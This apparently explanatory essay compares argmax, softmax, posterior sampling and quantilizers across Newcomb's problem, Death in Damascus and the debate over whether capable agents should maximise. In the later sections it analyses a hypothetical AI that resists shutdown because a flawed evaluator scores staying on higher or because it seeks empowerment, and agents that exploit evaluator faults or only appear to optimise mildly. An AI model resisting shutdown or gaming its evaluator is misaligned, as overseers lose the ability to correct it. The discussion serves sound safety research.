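An agent with β = 0, which ignores the scores and picks at random, averages $500,500. At β = 0.001 per dollar, softmax one-boxes about 27% of the time and averages about $270,000. At β = 0.01 per dollar, it almost always two-boxes and averages about $1,045.

This example does not show that randomness is better in general. The best policy here is to one-box every time, with no randomness, because V(p) keeps rising until p = 1. Softmax never one-boxes more than half the time, because one-boxing always has the lower score. Always taking the lowest-scoring action would earn 1,000,000 here, but it would be a bad rule for other problems. The advantage of randomness also depends on the predictor. If the predictor left the opaque box empty for every agent that randomises, the random agent would average 500, half as much as argmax.

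Posterior sampling does not help if the agent's hypotheses are about what is in the box. Two-boxing is better whether the box is full or empty, so the agent takes both boxes after every draw.

In most versions of the problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing pays 990,000 on average and two-boxing pays 11,000, so an agent that learns these averages and uses argmax will one-box. They consider the version where the predictor knows only the choice probabilities more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know them without being able to predict each random draw.

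Philosophers disagree about the right choice. In causal decision theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, so the agent should two-box, because the act cannot change what is already in the box. In evidential decision theory, the value depends on what one would expect on learning that the agent had taken the act, so the agent should one-box. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing. The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, defenders of two-boxing reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can also accept that, before the predictor acts, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box.

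### Where a learning agent can settle

Bell and colleagues model these situations as Newcomblike decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the reward and the next state depend on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike process, they can also depend on the agent's policy, which is its choice probabilities in every state. The researchers study agents that learn a score for each action, as in Q-learning, and choose by ε-greedy or softmax with randomness that decreases to zero.

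A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest value given that policy. Always one-boxing is not ratifiable in the version above, because at p = 1, two-boxing is worth 1,001,000. The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time.

Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one. Suppose the policy converges to one that chooses action *a* with positive probability, although action *b* is worth more under that policy. The environment's response then converges too, so the agent's scores approach the true values, and *b*'s score stays above *a*'s. As the randomness fades, the probability of *a* must fall to zero, which contradicts the assumption.

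The proof requires the agent to keep trying b so that b's score is accurate. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees only that the actions the policy still takes are equally good, which is trivially true of any policy that always takes the same action. An agent that uses argmax, starts with both scores at zero and happens to one-box first will receive 1,000,000 and never try two-boxing. Getting stuck on an action lowered argmax's reward in the earlier examples, but here it produces the best possible result.

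A ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment. There may be several ratifiable policies, some better than others. In one game, the agent's opponent draws its action from the agent's own policy. The agent earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, but the agent earns an average of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

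The theorem does not guarantee that the agent's policy converges. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem uses ε-greedy with a tiny ε, scores each action by its average past reward and currently one-boxes. It earns about 1,001,000 each time it explores two-boxing, so two-boxing eventually has the higher average and the agent switches. The predictor now expects two-boxing, so the agent earns only 1,000 on the next round, and it switches back because one-boxing has the higher average again. That reward was 999,000 below the average for one-boxing, and each exploratory try is only 1,000 above it, so the agent needs about 999 more tries before it switches again. Its policy never converges, but it one-boxes nearly all the time.

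### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced a problem in which the best policy is random. In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) quotes their story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. An appointment book based on reliable predictions had listed Aleppo weeks before.

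In Bell and colleagues' version, surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and Death draws a city from the man's own choice probabilities. If the man stays in Damascus with probability p, staying is worth 10 × (1 − p) and leaving is worth 10 × p, so his expected value is

V(p) = 20 × p × (1 − p).

This is 0 if he is certain to stay or certain to leave, and reaches its maximum of 5 at p = 1/2.

The table shows what happens if the man starts at p = 0.9 and repeatedly recalculates his choice probabilities, each time assuming that Death expects the previous ones. Under posterior sampling, he draws Death's location from his beliefs and goes to the other city.

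| Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Softmax, β = 1, moving a tenth of the way each time | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Argmax keeps switching cities because Death will be in whichever one it selects. At p = 1/2 both cities are equally good, so softmax stays there at any β. If p differs from 1/2 by a small amount d, the gap between the two values is −20 × d, and softmax moves the next p to about 1/2 − 5 × β × d, so the deviation shrinks only if β is below 0.2. With a higher β, the man can still reach even odds by changing his probabilities gradually. Armendt describes the same process in a person deliberating about a single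 choice, where each step toward one city is new evidence that Death will be there. Deliberation that adjusts continuously, or in steps that get smaller, settles at one half.

An ε-greedy agent that keeps exploring cannot converge here, because the only ratifiable policy is to choose both actions with equal probability, and the agent always favours one. A softmax agent can often converge. Bell and colleagues simulated a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. In at least 20,000 runs per setting, softmax reliably converged to this policy if β rose slowly enough.

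Softmax doesn't always converge, no matter how slowly β rises. Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions, the Repellor Problem, in which choosing uniformly is the only ratifiable policy but softmax moves away from it. They prove that the policy almost surely never converges. They also conjecture that softmax fails in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities. If the agent plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, rock is worth −2.7, paper −2.6 and scissors −3.7. Rock is worth only −3 under uniform play, but playing it more often raises its value because the opponent then plays paper less. The agent therefore has little reason to return to uniform play. In five simulated runs, softmax did not appear to converge.

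Randomising also fails if the predictor can reproduce the agent's random draws. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a predictor that simulates an agent before deciding which of two boxes will contain $3. If the agent and its simulated copy can randomise independently, the best policy is to choose a box at random. If they cannot, the best policy is to take neither box. Similarly, a traveller who used a computer program to pick a city would gain nothing if Death could run the program with the same random numbers.

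### Actions with zero probability

Let s be a hidden fact, such as what is in the box, and u(s, a) the value of taking action a when s is true. Everitt and colleagues give formulas for both decision theories, which here reduce to

evidential value of a = Σ P(s | a) × u(s, a)

causal value of a = Σ P(s) × u(s, a).

One example used against evidential decision theory is a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is evidence of having the parasite, so the theory advises against it, even though petting does not cause the infection.

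Unlike the causal formula, the evidential formula needs P(a), because it uses P(s | a) = P(s and a)/P(a). This ratio is 0/0 if the agent is certain that it won't take a. An agent that knows its scores and that it uses argmax can work out its own action, so it gives every other action probability zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model of itself to give every action a positive probability, even though its actual policy is deterministic.

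*Embedded Agency* uses a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill to illustrate the problem. Suppose an agent is certain it will take the five and believes it would get nothing if it took the ten. It takes the five, so it never observes anything that contradicts this belief. The same can happen to an agent that searches for logical proofs about its options. It can prove that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing, because it does not take the ten and a false premise implies anything.

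Exploration fixes this if the agent actually takes every action sometimes, because it then gets data on the ten-dollar bill and its estimate improves. Softmax with a finite β explores this way automatically. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special cases and learn nothing about its normal choices. Being unsure of its own action is also not enough. An agent might believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and always turn left because it associates turning right with being broken.

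Even real exploration measures only the value of taking an action unpredictably. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read its source code. A rare, random theft might succeed because the interviewer cannot foresee it, but an applicant that steals as a policy won't get the job. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes 99% of the time averages 990,000 when it one-boxes and 991,000 when it explores by two-boxing. Both averages are correct, but if the agent switches to two-boxing permanently, it earns only 1,000 each time.

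Sometimes exploration cannot produce the data an agent needs. The essay *CDT=EDT=UDT* considers a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent and a perfect predictor simulates how the agent would act if it saw that both were full. In reality, the agent sees a full large box only if it would then leave the small one. It therefore never observes what happens when it sees two full boxes and takes both, so no amount of exploration can test its beliefs about that case. The essay suggests that the agent could learn from simulations of itself, but does not give a working algorithm.

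### Scoring whole policies

An agent can avoid many of these difficulties by scoring each policy as a whole and applying argmax to policies instead of actions. Maximising V(p) gives p = 1 in Newcomb's problem and p = 1/2 in Death in Damascus.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent consider a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them. Their agent picks the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the hypotheses in the set.

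In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy A predicts one-boxing with probability p × (2A − 1) + (1 − A). Increasing p therefore raises the expected value if 10 × (2A − 1) exceeds 1, which is true when A is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it. But the researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it scored whole policies, and an agent that maximised ordinary expected value over policies would have done the same.

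Another experiment tested the worst-case reasoning without a predictor. Two slot machines pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability of 99% or 1%. Regret here is relative to the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

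| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Argmax | 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 |
| 99% | Argmax | 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Argmax | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
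| 1% | Posterior sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 |

The prior mattered far more than the choice between argmax and posterior sampling. With the right prior, argmax matched the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, and posterior sampling did somewhat worse because it tried the dangerous machine more often. With the wrong prior, both Bayesian agents usually kept playing the dangerous machine until it caused a catastrophe.

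The infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret when nearly all worlds were safe. Each choice of the worse machine there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such choices.

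## The argument over whether capable agents should maximise

Theorists often picture an ideally capable agent as one that scores every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 100 steps has 10¹⁰⁰ plans. In 2022, Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this picture is a poor ideal. They reasoned that among so many plans, some will be adversarial, meaning that they exploit a fault in the evaluator and so outscore every good plan, and argmax will choose one of these.

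Their main illustration is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could get him to care about hard work, or to care about finding plans that she would rate highly. Both versions of the boy behave well at first, but as the second gets cleverer, he finds faults in his mental model of his mother. Perhaps the model gives an ordinary good day a rating of 8 or 9, but returns 10 million if he scribbles strange symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head at a certain angle. He doesn't have to tamper with anything physical, because the model is in his own head.

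Turner and Baker expect the same problem with simple goals. Suppose a designer scores plans by how many diamonds a model predicts will exist in 100 years. The winning plan might make diamonds that last only until the count, exploit an error in the model's predictions, or produce objects that the model misclassifies as diamonds. Shrinkage does not fully solve this, because a wide enough search will also find plans for which the prior or the assumed reliability is badly wrong.

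The argument depends on how the evaluator's errors are distributed. If they are independent and normal, considering more plans keeps improving the choice, as in the earlier examples. Turner and Baker's argument requires a few plans to have errors far larger than the real differences between plans. This is plausible for an evaluator that has to score plans unlike anything in its data, but they support it with thought experiments rather than measurements. They also accept that the optimizer's curse varies in severity. For example, someone who compares three research projects while in a bad mood may choose the wrong one, but the mistake is unlikely to be fatal.

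Maximising can do harm even when the evaluator has no such faults. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Sven Neth, discusses when it is harmful to maximise a simplified stand-in for what people care about, such as test scores for education, and suggests that this is a problem for applying decision theory. Suppose a school divides 10 hours a week between tested skills (t hours) and untested ones (u hours), and its pupils benefit by √t + √u. An equal split gives a benefit of 4.47. If the school maximises test results, it spends all 10 hours on tested skills and the benefit falls to 3.16, even though the tests measure those skills perfectly.

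### Would a maximiser win?

Wei Dai replied that giving up argmax could be a disadvantage, because an AI that doesn't maximise will lose a fair competition with another developer's AI that does. Turner thought the maximiser would be at a disadvantage. An agent that searches every plan has to spend effort finding adversarial plans and then protecting its evaluator against them, so it would do better to leave large parts of the plan space unsearched.

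A simple model shows what each side gets right. Suppose the true values of ordinary plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the agent scores these plans accurately. One plan in a million is adversarial. It gets the top score but is worth −1,000.

| Plans searched | Average value of the best ordinary plan | Chance of choosing an adversarial plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
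| 10 | 1.54 | 0.001% | 1.53 |
| 300 | 2.88 | 0.03% | 2.58 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% | 2.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1% | −6.1 |

The expected value is highest at about 300 plans, so Turner is right that a longer search can be a mistake by the agent's own standards. But about 96% of the time, an agent that searches 10,000 plans still finds a better one than an agent that searches 300, so the reckless agent will probably win a single contest. Its designer has even less reason to limit the search if other people bear most of the loss when it fails.

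Charles Foster suggested that a sensible agent would predict the results of both plans and search methods. It would foresee that exhaustive search leads to an adversarial plan and reject the method. In the table, such an agent would stop at about 300 plans. The agent is still using argmax, but over search methods instead of plans, and this works only if it knows how common adversarial plans are. An agent that believed they were one in a billion would search about 200,000 plans and have nearly a one-in-five chance of choosing an adversarial one.

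Dai also asked whether an agent that excludes some plans from its search is still maximising over the rest. Dai pointed out that people consider only a few plans at a time, yet still fall for scams and join cults. Turner answered that other people usually design these traps, and that an agent which cares about diamonds themselves has no reason to look for plans that would deceive it. Dai doubted the first point, since many harmful ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and added that an AI as capable as human society might need to search as widely as society does. Turner became more concerned about dangerous ideas as a result but did not give up the main argument.

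Turner's alternative is an agent whose values guide its search. In a rough sketch of the planner, the agent starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes at a time and adopts the first that it predicts will produce more diamonds. This avoids scoring every plan, but each change still has to beat the current score, so the process favours errors that raise the score. Hu and Tang's language models improved their instructions in a similar way. They made only four proposals per generation, yet the scores on small selection sets greatly overstated the real gains. Turner's planner might avoid the most extreme adversarial plans, but it would still be subject to the optimizer's curse.

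### Replacing argmax with softmax

Another commenter thought the whole debate rested on a misunderstanding. They argued that predictions become less certain the further ahead an agent looks, so an agent that takes the highest score is selecting for noise. On this view, useful planners will use something more like softmax or soft actor-critic, and arguments about the dangers of argmax will not apply to them.

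Dai asked which of those arguments would fail. If an AI has a flawed evaluator that scores staying switched on far above being shut down, argmax always avoids the shutdown, but softmax almost always does too. The table shows how the probability of the lower-scoring option depends on β times the gap between the two scores.

| β × gap | Odds against the lower-scoring option | Times chosen in a million decisions |
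|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 269,000 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 6,700 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 45 |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 0.002 |

At β × gap = 10, an AI that made this choice once a day would accept shutdown about once every 60 years. If it had 1,000 equally attractive ways to stay on, shutdown would be about 1,000 times less likely. A much lower β would make shutdown more likely, but it would also make the AI worse at everything else. The randomness can also be dangerous. If the lower-scoring option were a disaster, correctly scored as bad, the AI would still choose it about 45 times in a million decisions.

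The commenter was right that noise makes large gaps unreliable, but shrinkage deals with this more directly than softmax. Suppose the estimated gap is 10, with a typical error of 10, while true gaps average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean of the gap is about 0.1. At β = 1, softmax chooses the higher-scoring option more than 99.99% of the time if it uses the raw estimate, but only 52% of the time if it uses the posterior mean. For a single decision, argmax on the posterior means is at least as good as softmax.

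The commenter was also optimistic because, as uncertainty builds up, agents with different goals should all come to favour empowerment, which means keeping the ability to influence what happens later. Small mistakes in an AI's goals would then matter less. Dai still did not see why the argument against argmax would fail for softmax. The prediction about empowerment is also not reassuring in the shutdown example. An AI that is switched off has no influence, so an agent that seeks influence whatever its goals are would have a reason to resist shutdown even if its goals were correct.

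### A planner that samples whole futures

In a related online debate, a sceptic proposed a planner that samples complete futures by softmax at a low temperature, and argued that any capable planner must guard against adversarial plans. The other participant, an optimist about practical planners, agreed that this one would need an evaluator without exploitable faults, but thought it impossible to score every future and unwise to try. The sceptic replied that the planner doesn't always have to score futures one by one. If the world model has a simple enough structure, an algorithm called belief propagation can sample from the same distribution efficiently.

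The optimist preferred a planner that learns to generate plans like those that worked before, scores a limited number and picks a good one. The optimist compared this to drawing 10,000 pictures from an image generator trained on faces and keeping the five that a face detector scores highest. Those five would almost certainly be faces, even if the detector gives its highest scores to meaningless patterns, because the generator rarely produces them. The sceptic accepted this prediction, but thought that although choosing one picture out of 10,000, which is equivalent to halving the possibilities about 13 times, might be safe, more selection would not be.

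Suppose a generator produces an adversarial plan with probability 10⁻³⁰. Keeping the best of 10,000 draws can raise this to at most 10⁻²⁶, however high the plan scores, so limiting the number of draws protects this planner. A softmax planner that uses the generator as its reference distribution instead multiplies the plan's relative probability by exp(β × its advantage in score). If the other plans all score about the same, the adversarial plan becomes the most likely choice once β × advantage exceeds ln(10³⁰), or about 69. Limiting how high a score can go therefore protects a softmax planner.

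In a separate exchange, Foster objected to treating such sampling as another form of argmax. Softmax with a KL penalty maximises over distributions of plans, and a single draw from the best distribution need not be the best plan. One commenter gave the example of a request for a 600-token essay praising a company. Sampling from a language model will usually give a reasonable essay, whereas searching for the most probable text of that length might give the word "good" repeated to the end.

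The two sides still disagreed about which plans a limited search leaves out. If it leaves out plans at random, it offers little protection. If a million of 10¹² possible plans are adversarial, a search of a random 0.1% of all plans still includes about 1,000 adversarial ones, and argmax will pick one. The optimist expected practical planners to leave out adversarial plans in particular. For example, an agent trained to earn money by completing tasks never counterfeits money during training, so training never rewards it for considering the idea. The sceptic described an agent whose evaluator wrongly prefers blue diamonds. Training teaches the agent to seek out blueness, so when it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may paint its diamonds blue. The sceptic saw no reason why the plans an agent fails to consider should be the ones its evaluator misjudges.

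Measurements in language models partly support the sceptic. In Yu and colleagues' tests on school maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers drawn from an ordinary model increased to 512. But the selected answers were mundane mistakes rather than elaborate deceptions. A limited search can therefore find faults in today's evaluators, but these results give little evidence of how often a more capable planner would find catastrophic ones.

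### Matching the search to the evaluator

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen (2023) proposed that an agent should select less strongly when its evaluator is less reliable. Turner and Baker had asked how anyone would choose a quantilizer's trusted distribution and cutoff. Gillen suggested using a model of human behaviour for the distribution and setting the cutoff with a generalisation bound, an upper limit on the evaluator's average error in situations like those in its training data.

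Suppose the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the trusted distribution, and their average error there is at most ε, counting errors in either direction as positive. A quantilizer that keeps the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2. It makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so its average error is at most ε/q. Its average true value is therefore at least

1 − q/2 − ε/q.

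This guarantee is highest at q = √(2ε), where it equals 1 − √(2ε). With ε = 0.02, the agent should sample from the top 20% and can expect a true value of at least 0.8. With ε = 0.005, it can sample from only the top 10% and expect at least 0.9. When the bound takes this form, a quantilizer is always the best rule. Gillen's version uses a different measure of error, and the best rule sometimes avoids the highest-scoring actions as well as the low-scoring ones, because the highest scores are too uncertain.

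Loose bounds make the agent more cautious than it needs to be. Gillen mentions a program for recognising handwritten digits whose error was about 1.8% but whose error bound was about 16%. Under the formula, an agent with ε = 0.16 would sample from the top 57%, with a guarantee of only 0.43. With ε = 0.018, it would sample from the top 19%, with a guarantee of 0.81. Gillen acknowledges that people would be tempted to bypass such limits on an agent's ability.

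The bound also gives no guarantee in situations that the training data never cover. A planner trained to select mildly might only appear to do so, and a quantilizer might build a successor that maximises. One commenter pointed out that almost every method of softening a choice is optimal against some imagined set of errors, as softmax is against the adversary described earlier. Proving that a method is optimal is therefore not enough, because the errors it assumes must also match the evaluator's actual errors. Gillen's relatively modest aim was an assistant for alignment research that works on limited tasks.

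### Spreading effort across causes

The same argument arises when a group decides what to work on. Gavin Leech and Jan Kulveit apply it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Its members often talk as if they should score a list of causes and put everything into the best one. Leech and Kulveit argue that this sends too many people to one cause, leaves nothing for exploration and encourages wasteful switching whenever two causes have similar scores. They propose that the community divide its effort by softmax, starting at a high temperature and lowering it as members learn more.

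Diminishing returns justify spreading effort even without softmax. Suppose 100 people can work on three causes, and x people produce a benefit of 7√x in the first, 6√x in the second and 5√x in the third.

| Rule | People in each cause | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the top cause | 100, 0, 0 | 70 |
| Softmax on 7, 6 and 5, β = 1 | 67, 24, 9 | 102 |
| Equal split | 33, 33, 33 | 104 |
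| Argmax over allocations | 45, 33, 23 | 105 |

Argmax does badly when it chooses among causes but gives the best result when it chooses among complete allocations. Softmax comes close to that result here, though an equal split that ignores the scores does slightly better than softmax. Changing the units of the scores also changes the softmax split but not the best allocation.

One person deciding where to work can also use argmax, as long as the scores measure the benefit of adding one more person. With 67, 24 and 9 people already in the three causes, the next person would add about 0.43, 0.61 or 0.81 respectively, so the cause with the lowest original score is now the best choice. Leech and Kulveit similarly distinguish allocating a few extra resources from dividing up the total.

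Exploration does not require softmax either. A community can add to each cause's score the value of what it would learn, like the bonus for the lesser-known slot machine in the Horizon Task. A commenter objected that Leech and Kulveit had not shown softmax to be even approximately optimal, and pointed to the Gittins index, a score that includes the value of learning about an option. Always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal in a standard class of problems with independent options, but not necessarily when learning about one option also gives information about another. The best policy can then be extremely hard to calculate. Softmax needs much less calculation, but its β has no direct connection to the value of information.

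Softmax does not by itself stop people switching between causes. Someone who drew one of three causes each year, with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, would switch in about 49% of years. Leech and Kulveit recommend that individuals stay with a cause while the community remains spread out, but they admit that this answer is vague. Including a penalty for switching in the scores would have a similar effect under argmax.

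In an appendix on "enlightened argmax", Leech and Kulveit concede most of these points. Perfectly informed and coordinated people could account for personal fit, crowding and exploration and then maximise. Maximising goes wrong, they say, when people apply it to individual causes instead of whole portfolios or ways of deciding. Their practical case for softmax is that most people cannot work out the best allocation for themselves, so they rely on rankings from a few central organisations. If everyone maximises, an error in such a ranking can send them all to the wrong cause, whereas softmax keeps some people working on the one that is actually best.
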